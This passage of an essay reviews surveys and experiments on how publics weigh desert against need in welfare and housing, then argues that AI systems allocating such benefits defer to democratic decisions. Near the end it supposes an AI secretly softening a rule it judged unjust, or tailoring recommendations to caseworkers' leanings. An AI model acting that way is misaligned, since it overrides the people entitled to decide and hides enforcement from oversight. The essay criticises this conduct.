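In the survey, the last principle, "entitlement", means inherited privilege rather than what the rules give a person. Majorities in 23 of the 27 countries rejected it. Europeans were much more divided over equality than over equity, and majorities supported equality in only 13 countries.

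Most Europeans therefore accept both need and reward for work. The two views are consistent because the equity statement is about pay and the need statement is about care for the poor. Someone who agrees with both may think, like Miller, that different principles suit different relationships. We can't tell from either answer how that person would choose between two applicants for one flat.

Survey respondents also learned what the worst-paid tenth of full-time workers in their country earned, and a large majority called it unfairly low. These workers are short of money and work full time, so need and desert both support paying them more. The harder cases for a welfare office are people who have only one of the two claims.

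### Luck and merit in sixty countries

An experiment can force people to make a choice that they could avoid in a survey. The largest experiment on fairness appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. An earlier version of the article, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), describes choices by more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, collected by the polling company Gallup in 2018.

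Each participant decided what to pay a pair of real workers who had done the same online task. One worker was due to get $6 and the other nothing. The participant had no money at stake and could leave the payments alone, move some of the money or split it equally. The experiment had three versions.

| Version | Why one worker was due $6 | Payments to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each |
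| Merit | Better performance on the task | The same |
| Cost | A lottery | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each |

The researchers measured the inequality each participant left in place by dividing the difference between the two workers' payments by the total paid. The result is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented an early analysis of the data under the same title. In that analysis, inequality was on average 0.26 higher in the merit version than in the luck version, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05. Participants cared much more about how the inequality had arisen than about the money lost in correcting it.

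Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, distinguish three views of what is fair and write each as a formula. X is the total that two people earn, a is how much each produces, and p is the price each gets, which they can't control. The first person's fair share is:

egalitarian: X ÷ 2

meritocratic: X × a₁ ÷ (a₁ + a₂)

libertarian: X × a₁p₁ ÷ (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)

Suppose Ada makes 10 pots and happens to sell them at $6 each, while Bo makes 20 and sells them at $1.50 each. Together they earn $90. An egalitarian gives them $45 each. A meritocrat gives Ada $30 and Bo $60, because Bo made twice as many pots. A libertarian leaves Ada with her $60 and Bo with his $30.

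If Ada then fell ill and needed $50 for medicine, none of the three answers would change, because the formulas have no term for need. Participants in the experiment likewise knew nothing about the workers' health or bills, so someone who let a lottery winner keep all $6 might still have given the money to a hungry worker. The results show how people treat luck and performance, which bears on desert, but not how they weigh desert against need.

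### The dispute over luck

Each participant saw only one version, so the researchers had to estimate the share of people with each view by comparing groups. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's merit group leave the better worker with more, and 30 per cent of its luck group leave the lottery winner with more. The 30 per cent of the merit group who split the money equally count as egalitarians, and the 30 per cent of the luck group who leave the winner with more count as libertarians. The difference of 40 points between the groups is the estimated share of meritocrats.

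*A global geography of justice*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, put the worldwide shares at about 50 per cent meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians. These figures are doubtful. The article also gives an average inequality of 0.678 in the merit version. If 30 per cent of people had split the money equally, the average could not exceed 0.7, so almost everyone else would have had to leave the better worker with all $6 instead of choosing the middle option. The article also reports that 35 to 40 per cent of people in China accept inequality from luck, but the University of Zurich's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Luck or merit?*, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains made by chance.

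The broad pattern is more certain than the percentages. People in different countries disagree mainly about luck. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, and the other two have substantial support in many countries. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, the economist Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says that Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and Chinese participants the most. He still calls Norway meritocratic rather than egalitarian, because Norwegians were much more willing to accept a gap when one worker had performed better. That fits the European survey, where Norwegians were the least likely to want equal incomes.

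Tungodden also warns that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. A participant who believes this may have thought the lottery winner was meant to win. If so, the apparent difference in principle is partly a difference in beliefs about the world.

### Disagreement about principles and about facts

Politicians who want more redistribution often assume that their opponents have different values. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, tested how much of the disagreement comes from values and how much from beliefs about the facts. They asked 1,975 Americans to decide both the luck case and the merit case, so they could classify each person instead of only estimating the share of people who held each view. About 50 per cent were meritocrats, 12 per cent egalitarians and 5 per cent libertarians. The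 other third fitted none of the three views. Participants also said how much they thought merit or luck explained success and poverty in the United States, and whether they supported policies such as universal health care.

Egalitarians and libertarians differed in their support for redistribution by nearly twice as much as the highest and lowest income groups did. The difference between egalitarians and libertarians shrank but remained substantial after the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds and beliefs.

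Among meritocrats, beliefs about the causes of inequality mattered just as much. Those who put inequality down mainly to luck supported redistribution as strongly as egalitarians did, and those who put it down mainly to merit opposed redistribution at least as strongly as libertarians did. The pattern also held among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium.

In the 60-country data, Almås and colleagues found no correlation between people's principles and their beliefs about the causes of inequality, so a council can't infer one from the other. It would have to ask about each separately. For instance, it could ask residents how many homeless people they think have worked, and then how much having worked should count.

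The shares also depend on how researchers define the groups. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025) applies the word "libertarian" to people who want no redistribution, who make up 35 per cent of its respondents. Its largest group, at 39 per cent, wants to redistribute opportunities. Harrs and Sterba apply the word only to people who left two particular payments unequal, and they classify 5 per cent of respondents as libertarians.

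### What people count as merit

Americans don't consistently share many philosophers' view that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) reports a large survey in which Americans accepted inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after the researchers accounted for how much control respondents thought people have over each.

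The economist Peter Andre has found a similar gap in judgements of effort. In his main experiment, some workers were randomly assigned higher pay per task, and they tended to do more tasks. Participants who could redistribute the earnings still rewarded the workers who had done more, and made little allowance for the lower rate that had discouraged the others. Andre calls such judgements "shallow", and found that they can also occur when racism or poverty has shaped people's choices.

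A council using Roemer's method would compare Marta's five years of contributions only with those of other long-term carers, and would conclude that she had made as much effort as Peter. Andre's results suggest that many people would simply compare her five years with Peter's thirty. A council that wanted to use Roemer's correction might therefore have to argue for it against popular opinion.

### Experiments that include need

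In 1984 the economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published a study of young applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They asked how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want only the vitamins. Jones gets 100 milligrams of vitamins from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Eighty-two per cent of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest, which leaves each with 800 milligrams.

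Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave other respondents a version in which Jones and Smith differed in taste. Jones likes grapefruit twice as much as Smith does and dislikes avocados, while Smith likes both equally. The arithmetic is identical, but respondents evidently distinguished needs from wants, because now only 28 per cent chose the division that made the two equally well off. The most popular choice, at 35 per cent, gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the most total enjoyment.

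When the researchers reduced what Jones could absorb to 20 milligrams per grapefruit, most people gave him all 12, although Smith would have got more than twice as much from each. These respondents put the person who was worse off ahead of the person who would benefit more. But neither man had done anything to earn the fruit, so desert was not a factor.

"Needs Versus Entitlements" (2013), by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, tested how people weigh need against earnings. The "entitlements" in the title are claims acquired by earning money, which is closer to desert in the sense used here. Participants in Norway and Germany worked for pay and then decided how to share the earnings with participants in Uganda and Tanzania, two of the world's poorest countries. Their choices depended heavily on who had earned the money and less on need, despite the large differences in wealth. However, the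 Norwegians and Germans were dividing money that they had partly earned themselves, so selfishness may have made the argument from earnings more attractive to them, whereas a resident judging Marta and Peter has no such interest.

In 2022 Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues reported an experiment in which a sample of German adults divided firewood between two imaginary people, so the participants had no personal stake in the result. In some versions one person needed more heat, and in others one had chopped less wood. The researchers also varied whether that person was responsible for the disadvantage.

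Respondents mostly compromised between need and contribution. They gave the needier person more than she had contributed, and they gave the person who had chopped less wood less than she needed. In both cases they gave less to someone who was responsible for her own disadvantage, but they did not dismiss her claim entirely, so most of them were not strict luck egalitarians.

Compromises like these can reveal a weight. Suppose a woman chopped 50 per cent of the wood but needs 60 per cent of it, and a respondent gives her 56 per cent. In a weighted sum, that answer implies that need counts for 0.6:

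0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56

A council could put a range of cases like this to residents and calculate the weight implied by each person's answers. It should be careful about applying the result to housing, because a flat can't be divided like firewood. A resident who would split the logs 56 to 44 has not said that the woman should get all of them, and might prefer a lottery when only one person can be housed.

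Some people may prefer a guaranteed minimum to any weight. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of students discuss principles for distributing income and agree on one before they knew what they would earn. More than three-quarters of the groups chose to guarantee a minimum and otherwise make average income as high as possible. Hardly any chose Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. The groups had to set the minimum themselves, and many worried that a high one would discourage work. Their support for a minimum therefore reflected concern about both need and incentives, and is little evidence of whether they thought high earners deserve their money.

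### How people judge claimants

In most of these experiments, participants know only one or two facts about the strangers they judge. Real claimants have histories, manners and accents, and the public reacts to all of them. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot studied how Dutch people judged different needy groups, and in 2000 he set out five criteria for these judgments, known to researchers by the initials CARIN.

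| Criterion | People are readier to help someone who | Marta and Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Control | could not have avoided the problem | Marta is ill, but some will say she chose to stop work |
| Attitude | is grateful and cooperative | Depends on how each behaves at the interview |
| Reciprocity | has given something back, or will | Peter has thirty years of contributions; Marta cared for her father without pay |
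| Identity | belongs to the same group as they do | Depends on who is judging |
| Need | is in greater need | Marta is worse off |

Deservingness, the public's judgement of who should be helped, is therefore much broader than desert. Control and reciprocity correspond roughly to bases that philosophers discuss, but attitude and identity are harder to defend. If Marta is curt with the housing officer because she can't breathe, an observer may like her less, but she has not lost any claim to a flat.

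Van Oorschot later compared 23 European countries and found that the public ranked four groups in the same order almost everywhere. Elderly people came first, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and then immigrants. The criteria can explain this ranking, but some of them are hard to separate. People may put pensioners first because nobody can avoid ageing, because pensioners have paid in or because everyone expects to grow old.

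In 2019 Tim Reeskens and Tom van der Meer gave Dutch respondents descriptions of unemployed people who differed in many ways at once. Foreign origin was among the traits that lowered support most, and good conduct made up for only part of the difference. A program trained to predict such judgements accurately would learn to penalise foreign-born applicants, which equality law in most democracies forbids.

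In *Just Deserts?*, Anderson and Dupont (2019) examined how claimants experience these criteria, using interviews with claimants, advocates and officials in six countries. They concluded that reciprocity often outweighed the other criteria. Claimants felt judged for their choices or pitied, and officials sometimes required activities that claimants found demeaning while failing to recognise their other activities as work. Some claimants thought the claiming process was unjust even when they got the money. The national teams planned to interview only a few claimants each, so the study can't establish how common these experiences are. It suggests that a scheme that faithfully follows the public's criteria may still humiliate the people it helps, as Elizabeth Anderson feared.

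### Lazy or unlucky

The Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen has a simpler theory of how people make these judgements. He argues that they use a deservingness heuristic, a quick mental rule based on signs of effort. People want to help someone in trouble who seems unlucky, but not someone who seems lazy. Petersen thinks the rule evolved in small groups, where people benefited from helping those who would help in return and avoiding those who only took. People now apply it to national benefits claimed by millions of people they will never meet.

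The evolutionary part is hard to test, but there is good evidence that effort matters a great deal. IPSP describes an experiment in which the effort of the poor influenced support for redistribution more than any other factor. This was equally true for poor and rich respondents.

In 2014, Lene Aarøe and Petersen tested the heuristic in Denmark and the United States, which have very different welfare states. They first asked representative samples what came to mind about people on welfare. Americans were more likely to mention laziness, and Danes bad luck. They then described a man receiving benefits and asked whether the rules should be stricter for people like him. Some respondents learned nothing more about him. Some read that he had always worked until an injury at work and was keen to return. Others read that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to find one.

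When respondents had no further information, Danes were more generous than Americans. The difference almost disappeared once respondents had read the two extra sentences. Both groups wanted to help the injured man and were reluctant to help the healthy one. Much of the disagreement between the countries therefore seems to have come from what people imagined when they heard the word "welfare".

People might still disagree even if they knew the facts. The two descriptions were extreme, and in each one need, effort and past work all supported the same judgment. Marta's case combines a serious illness with a short work record that has a sympathetic explanation. Danes and Americans might well disagree about her, or about how much a year of caring should count. The experiment also measured opinions right after people read the description, and the old stereotypes may have returned by the next election.

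### Wording, stereotypes and averages

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. In the mid-1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, asked some respondents whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and others whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". No more than about a quarter said yes to the first question, compared with over 60 per cent for the second, though the phrases cover much of the same spending. A council would likewise get different results if it asked about "rewarding contribution" than if it asked about "penalising illness", even though its formula might do both.

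Stereotypes are harder to remove because respondents don't mention them. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that Black people made up 62 per cent of the poor people pictured in three American news magazines between 1988 and 1992, but 29 per cent of poor Americans. He also found that white Americans who thought Black people lazy were much more likely to oppose welfare. If a city asked how much support "people on benefits" deserve and used the answers to set a weight, it could mistake a false belief about a group for a value judgement.

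Aarøe and Petersen's experiment suggests that describing specific cases to respondents would partly solve this problem. Respondents who read about Marta's illness and her father don't have to guess why she stopped working. The survey can also vary one fact at a time to find out which ones matter, and include facts that should not matter, such as a foreign-sounding name, to see whether they do. If the name changes people's answers, the council can leave that effect out of its formula. But the survey can't show which of the public's reasons are legitimate, so the council has to decide that itself.

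Averages can hide the disagreement that the survey was meant to find. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran an earlier version of the luck and merit experiment with about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway. Participants left an average inequality of 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway, because there were more libertarians among the Americans and more egalitarians among the Norwegians. The higher American average does not show that Americans care more about merit, since the share of meritocrats was slightly lower in the United States, at 37.5 per cent against 42.5 per cent.

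Averaging people's views can produce an allocation that neither side would choose. Suppose, in the example of five households competing for two flats, that half the residents think need should have a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.9. With 0.3 the flats go to R and T, and with 0.9 they go to P and S. With the average weight, 0.6, they go to Q and R, although neither half would have chosen Q. That might be a sensible compromise, since Q comes third on both lists. Separate budgets would instead give one flat to each side's first choice, P and T. Somebody has to choose between these ways of respecting a divided public, even though calculating an average conceals that choice.

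### From what people believe to what is right

Suppose a survey avoided all these problems and found that 70 per cent of residents, well informed and asked about realistic cases, would give the flat to Peter. That still would not show that Peter should have it, because majorities have sincerely supported unjust rules.

Some philosophers nevertheless give public opinion a role in finding out what justice requires. Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* that a theory of justice should be tested against what ordinary people believe, because their judgements are what any theory has to explain. Adam Swift, another political theorist, has objected that a belief doesn't become better justified because many people hold it. He thinks opinion matters in other ways, for instance by limiting what a government can achieve. A surprising survey result would therefore give Miller a reason to reconsider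 a principle, while Swift might treat it only as a reason to expect opposition.

There is reason to be cautious about these beliefs, because people's circumstances may shape them. Almås and colleagues cite research by Abigail Barr and others in which people who had been unemployed became less willing to recognise claims based on earnings. In Norway, 15-year-olds from poor and less educated families are more likely than others to split money equally. In the 60-country data, people in more unequal societies accepted more inequality in the experiment, but the researchers can't tell whether people's attitudes led to the inequality in their society or resulted from it. If people accept inequality because they live with it, their acceptance is weak evidence that it is fair.

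## Whether AI should defer to a democratic decision

Even a well-informed majority can be wrong about whether Peter should have the flat, so a council that follows its residents needs a reason other than their being right. One possible reason is that the residents are entitled to decide, even if they decide badly. An AI system should then apply the rule that they or their representatives chose, whatever rule its developer would prefer. The argument has four premises:

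1. Informed and reasonable people disagree about how much desert and need should count.
2. A public scheme still has to apply one rule to everyone.
3. Believing that a view is correct does not give a developer, an official or an AI system the authority to impose it.
4. A procedure that gives each person an equal say does have that authority.

The AI should apply the outcome of the democratic procedure. Where the outcome leaves a question open, the AI should return that question to the people with the authority to answer it, meaning those whose decision others should accept even if they think it is mistaken.

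Much of this comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that elected legislatures, not courts, should have the last word on disputed rights. He was writing about judges, but the same objection would apply to an AI system that set aside a city's housing rules on moral grounds. The objection would be harder to answer in the AI's case, because elected politicians at least choose the judges of the US Supreme Court.

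### Reasonable disagreement

Waldron assumes a society in which most people take rights seriously and still disagree about them, even in central cases. For example, two people can both care about free speech and differ over whether the law may ban racist speech. He borrows Rawls's idea of the "burdens of judgment", that conscientious people who think hard about a difficult question will not all reach the same answer. There may still be a correct answer about Marta and Peter, but someone could reasonably deny it.

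But surveys suggest that some disagreement about welfare comes from false beliefs about claimants, and some comes from prejudice. Valentini argues in *Justice and Democracy* that justice itself requires democracy only where people disagree reasonably, and that otherwise democracy is at most a useful means to good results. A majority that turned Marta away because of her accent could not appeal to the first premise. But people who know all the facts about her can still disagree about her claim, so the premise holds for much of the dispute.

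Philosophers also disagree about how far reasonable disagreement extends. Rawls expected citizens with different religions and ways of life to share at least a family of similar views about justice, but Waldron thinks they reasonably disagree about justice too. According to Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Waldron's view counts against any theory that rests authority on a shared public conception of justice. Anyone who defends deference by drawing on both Waldron and Rawls has to address this conflict, because if Waldron is right, people can also reasonably dispute the limits on what a majority may do.

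### The need for one rule

Waldron uses the phrase "circumstances of politics" for situations in which people disagree but need a common decision. A city deciding who gets a vacant flat is in this situation, because leaving it empty is also a decision. Waldron remarks that people will never agree about what *Hamlet* means, but fortunately they don't have to settle it. Most discussion of the idea concentrates on the disagreement, but *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* argues that the need to act together is more fundamental.

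The city could avoid choosing one principle by reserving some flats for need and some for contribution, or by drawing lots. The argument allows this, but somebody still has to decide how many flats go into each category or who may enter the draw, and applicants have to live with that decision. The second premise rules out a scheme whose principle depends on which caseworker handles the file. A language model would create such a scheme if it inferred each caseworker's leanings from the way they phrased their requests and adjusted its recommendations to match.

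### Being right and having authority

Suppose a child misbehaves on a bus. Waldron says that her parent, not another passenger, has the right to decide whether to punish her, even if the passenger would decide better. Voting also separates being right from being entitled to decide. A resident who voted for Marta and lost can consistently believe that Marta should have the flat and that the council should give it to Peter. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that it arises under any theory that covers both what should happen and who should decide.

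Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what citizens owe one another when they use the power of the state. He argues that they should offer reasons they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, and he calls this public reason. His extreme example is Michael Servetus, whom John Calvin wanted to burn for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could expect him to accept them. Rawls applies this standard to judges, officials and candidates for office. In his view, people who insist on enacting "the whole truth" as they see it reject democratic citizenship.

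Two writers have extended public reason to AI. In a 2018 article, Reuben Binns argued that organisations should be able to justify their algorithms to the people affected by appealing to principles that all reasonable people could accept. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, points out that AI systems already help determine who gets welfare and public housing, and concludes that an organisation's private goals cannot justify using them there. Gabriel adds that developers have a duty to test the systems beforehand and explain in plain language how they perform, so that the public can debate them. In 2020, Gabriel had argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than for the one true moral theory.

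Public reason excludes some rules but does not choose between need and desert, because Peter can accept that a lung disease is relevant and Marta can accept that thirty years of contributions are. In *The Scope of Public Reason*, Quong (2004) finds no good grounds for limiting the standard to constitutional essentials and basic justice, rather than applying it to every decision in which citizens exercise power over one another. If it applies to every such decision, even the tie-breaker in a housing queue needs a public justification.

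Gabriel's essay supports deference only up to a point, because it also applies Rawls's difference principle to AI. The principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, so a council that favoured long contributors over sicker applicants would probably violate it. But a developer who built the principle into the software against the council's decision would be imposing a theory that many reasonable voters reject. It would fit the argument for deference better if Gabriel tried to persuade those voters to accept the principle.

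The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejects the third premise's emphasis on who decides. He has suggested that the quality of a procedure's results is the only good reason to choose it. On Raz's view, if a computer system judged desert better than any council, it should be the judge. Waldron accepts that results matter a great deal and that a clearly better institution would have a strong claim to decide. But people on both sides of the dispute would have to be able to recognise that it was better. They can't do this for judgments of blame, because no later event reveals whether Marta was at fault for leaving work. A system that argued more skilfully about blame would persuade more people without making them any better able to tell whether it was right.

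### Why an equal say matters

The fourth premise has two main defences. Waldron, quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), describes giving votes equal weight as "a way of respecting persons". Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) starts from the idea that a society should treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. People who disagree about justice can't all see this in the content of a law, since half of them may think the law unjust. But they can see it in a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. If Peter loses a vote on the housing rules, he knows that his opinion counted as much as anyone else's. He wouldn't have that assurance if an engineer had set the weight.

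David Estlund pointed out in 1997 that a coin toss would also treat everybody equally, so equality alone can't explain why people should vote. Waldron can reply that a vote, unlike a coin toss, takes each person's opinion into account. Estlund himself argues that democracy must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, which makes its authority depend partly on results, as Raz would want.

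People disagree about procedures as well. Residents might dispute whether to hold a referendum or leave the matter to councillors, and whether someone who sleeps in a car outside the city boundary may vote. Christiano once objected that Waldron would need a further procedure to settle each such dispute, then another to settle disputes about that one, without end. Waldron answers that a society has to choose some procedure anyway, and that disagreement about the choice doesn't entitle one side to impose its preferred result. He is right that every alternative has the same problem, but his answer doesn't show where the series stops. In practice it usually stops at institutions that already exist and work tolerably well, such as a council with statutory powers. Waldron asks only that they be in reasonably good order and make a real effort to treat citizens as equals.

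Unequal stakes are harder to deal with. Christiano thinks an equal say especially suits people with roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. People may have roughly equal stakes in a country's laws taken together, because almost everyone depends on its courts, schools and taxes. But in a vote on housing homeless people, Marta may lose her chance of a home, while a homeowner may only have to pay a little more tax.

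### When the rules are vague or silent

No statute settles every application, so critics can object that an AI system has nothing definite to defer to. If the system returned every doubtful case to the council, the council would soon be doing the caseworkers' job, but if it filled the gaps itself, it would be making moral choices that it may not make under the third premise.

There may be far fewer new questions than difficult cases. Suppose 200 of a city's 10,000 applications raise something the rules don't cover, and in 150 of them the question is whether unpaid care counts as contribution. The council can answer that once for all 150. Many of the others may depend on facts or ordinary wording, which a caseworker can handle. The system should refer a question to the council when different answers would change the balance between desert and need. Applying this test takes judgement, and the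 system will sometimes get it wrong.

Waldron opposes letting judges strike down legislation, but he respects the argument that legislators can't always foresee how their laws will affect people's rights. He supports letting courts point out such problems while the legislature keeps the final decision. A British court can declare that a law raises a problem of rights but leave it in force. New Zealand's attorney general must tell parliament when a bill appears to conflict with the country's bill of rights, and parliament still decides whether to pass it. An AI system that reads thousands of files could detect a pattern that councillors missed, such as carers repeatedly losing out, and report it to them without changing the rule.

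Returning a question takes time, and an applicant may be living in a car in winter while they wait. The council also needs to decide in advance what happens until a question is answered. For instance, it could offer temporary shelter to anyone in danger. Without such help, some of the people whom waiting harms most will in effect be denied support.

### Majorities that vote for deprivation

A council could vote to refuse all housing help to people with fewer than ten years of contributions. An AI system that always obeyed would then send Marta back to her car. Most people see this as a reason to limit deference, and the philosophers who defend majority decisions mostly agree. Christiano argues that majorities may decide within a framework that includes basic liberal rights and a minimum of economic resources. According to a summary of his argument in *The Constitution of Equality*, a majority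 has no legitimate authority to violate democratic or liberal rights, and its authority is weaker if it fails to secure a basic minimum for everyone. Rawls holds that any reasonable liberal view of justice must ensure that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms.

These limits follow from the case for democracy. If voting has authority because it treats people as equals, a vote that clearly denies someone equal standing loses that authority. Christiano gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from an election or two. Few people would say that the wishes of millions of voters outweigh this harm, even though it is small by comparison.

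Waldron accepts that majorities can be tyrannical but warns against calling every lost vote tyranny. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights it concerns. The danger of tyranny is greatest when they are the same people, as when white legislators outvote Black ones to keep privileges for white citizens. If many contributors voted for Marta and many sick people voted for Peter, the losers would have less reason to suspect that the winners were merely looking after themselves.

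The objection therefore supports guaranteeing everyone a floor, but only a modest one. Christiano says that if public equality required much more than democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, it would become as controversial as the disputes it should contain. A floor also doesn't determine whether Marta or Peter should get the only flat when both are homeless. It requires the city to find something, such as a safe room, for whoever doesn't get the flat, but the council can still choose how to rank the two.

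An AI system that set the floor itself would again be imposing its own view. The law should set the floor, and courts should be able to enforce it. Courts could supervise the system even on Waldron's argument, because he objects to judges overruling legislation but accepts that they may hold officials to the law. A housing office's software does an official's job, so if it applied a rule that the legislature never authorised, a court could order the office to stop.

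### Unequal influence

A rights floor is a weaker answer to the objection that poor people have an equal say only on paper. In research published in 2012, Martin Gilens found that when rich and poor Americans wanted different policies, what the poor wanted had almost no relation to what the government did. Other political scientists reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually agree, so the rich may often get their way because most people share their views, but this doesn't show that the poor have an equal say. Rawls also thought that public deliberation must be free from "the curse of money", because large donors otherwise distort it.

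This objection goes further than the previous one because it casts doubt on ordinary decisions above the floor. If homeless people had hardly any influence on a city's choice of weight, the choice has less authority over them. But that doesn't give anyone else authority. Waldron says a court has a claim to take over from a failing legislature only if it would do better, and the same must hold for a software company. The better remedy is to give poor people more influence on the decision.

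Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) measured how badly a majority can misjudge the people who depend on benefits. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, published in *Nature Communications*, they surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two of three experiments, participants read about AI programs that decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. They rated each program from 0 (definitely prefer a public servant) to 100 (definitely prefer the AI). Some gave their own views, while others answered as if they belonged to the other group, claimants as non-claimants and vice versa.

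| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, about a fifth of them claimants | 1,462, about half of them on Universal Credit |
| Speed of the AI | 1 to 6 weeks faster than an 8-week wait | 0 to 3 weeks faster than a 4-week wait |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% |
| Extra rejections that people accepted for each week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI | 5.9 points below non-claimants' | 5.7 points below |
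| Non-claimants' guess at claimants' answers | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guess at non-claimants' answers | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low, which could be chance |

The British participants earned a small bonus for accurate guesses, but non-claimants still guessed wrong. The researchers found no good evidence that knowing a claimant, having claimed another benefit or expecting to claim in future improved people's guesses. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

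In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy slightly less weight too. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants don't recognise, though the experiment couldn't show what it was.

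A national average can hide the difference between claimants and non-claimants. If claimants are a fifth of the population and are 5.9 points less willing to use AI, the average is only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' answer but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A city that designed its system for the average resident would therefore come much closer to satisfying non-claimants than claimants. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the researchers warn against designing welfare AI solely according to the will of the majority and call for claimants to help develop it.

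The results support giving claimants a direct part in the decision, since sympathetic non-claimants can't reliably speak for them. They don't show that claimants should outvote everyone else. The gap between the groups was about six points on a scale of 100, and individual answers varied far more, so this is not the kind of alignment that most worries Waldron. In the third experiment, claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy, so the claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them is most convincing in Britain. All three experiments collected separate answers online, so they can't show what people would have said after talking to one another. The questions were about speed and wrongful rejections, so we don't know whether non-claimants are equally bad at predicting claimants' views about desert and need.

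### The official who would have refused

An obedient AI system would also remove a protection that no statute mentions, which is the willingness of some caseworkers to resist a cruel rule. Suppose a city orders its 200 caseworkers to apply such a rule to 50 applications each, and a tenth of the caseworkers refuse or complain to a newspaper. They would be resisting the rule in 1,000 cases. A program that applied it to all 10,000 would raise no objection unless somebody had told it to.

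A floor written in advance protects only against the wrongs its drafters foresaw. This objection therefore also supports keeping people in the process who understand the decisions and have the power to stop them. One official who signs off thousands of results a week would not be enough.

Officials who refuse can be wrong. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had upheld their right to marry. A caseworker who despises people with addictions can lose their files on purpose. Open refusal is easier to defend than quiet sabotage because others can judge it and respond. Christiano says that people who disobey a law nonviolently and accept the punishment show their good faith.

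Nobody can punish a model in that way, and if every office uses the same model, its refusal works as a veto. If a system secretly softened a rule it judged unjust, the public could neither correct the rule nor learn that it was no longer enforced. It would be better for the system to stop openly when an instruction appears to breach a legal limit, and pass the case to a named official who is free to refuse.

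### How people judge an algorithm's decisions

Deference is easier to sustain if the people who lose can accept the result. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested how people react when an algorithm redistributes their money. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them up and let them choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings.

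Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. This figure hardly changed when the human decision-maker knew which of two paintings each participant preferred, a detail that can lead people to favour their own group, so fear of bias doesn't seem to explain the choice. Yet participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers accounted for what had been decided.

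Whether a decision followed any recognisable principle mattered much more. Participants tolerated decisions based on an ideal of fairness they did not share, but gave fairness ratings about 1.4 points lower to decisions that fitted no ideal. This lends some support to the argument for deference, since deference requires people to accept rules they disagree with.

The algorithm, which was based on a survey of 506 people, could make inconsistent decisions because it treated each kind of token separately. For example, when one person had earned 100 effort tokens and the other none, 76 per cent of respondents left the tokens alone and 22 per cent split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with the same probabilities. It might then equalise what people had earned by effort but let one of them keep everything from the coin toss, which no major theory of fairness recommends. Chugunova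 and Luhan report that 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones.

Copying public opinion one question at a time is different from applying a public decision, because a council can debate a whole rule and remove contradictions before anyone applies it. Councils that vote on each clause separately sometimes leave contradictions in.

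The experiment can't show how benefit claimants would react, because participants earned less than nine euros on average, nobody's home was at stake, and need played no part. In the British survey, by contrast, people slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was equally fast and accurate. Popularity would not give an algorithm authority anyway, just as a council doesn't immediately lose its authority when people stop liking it.

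### Acting on the best moral theory

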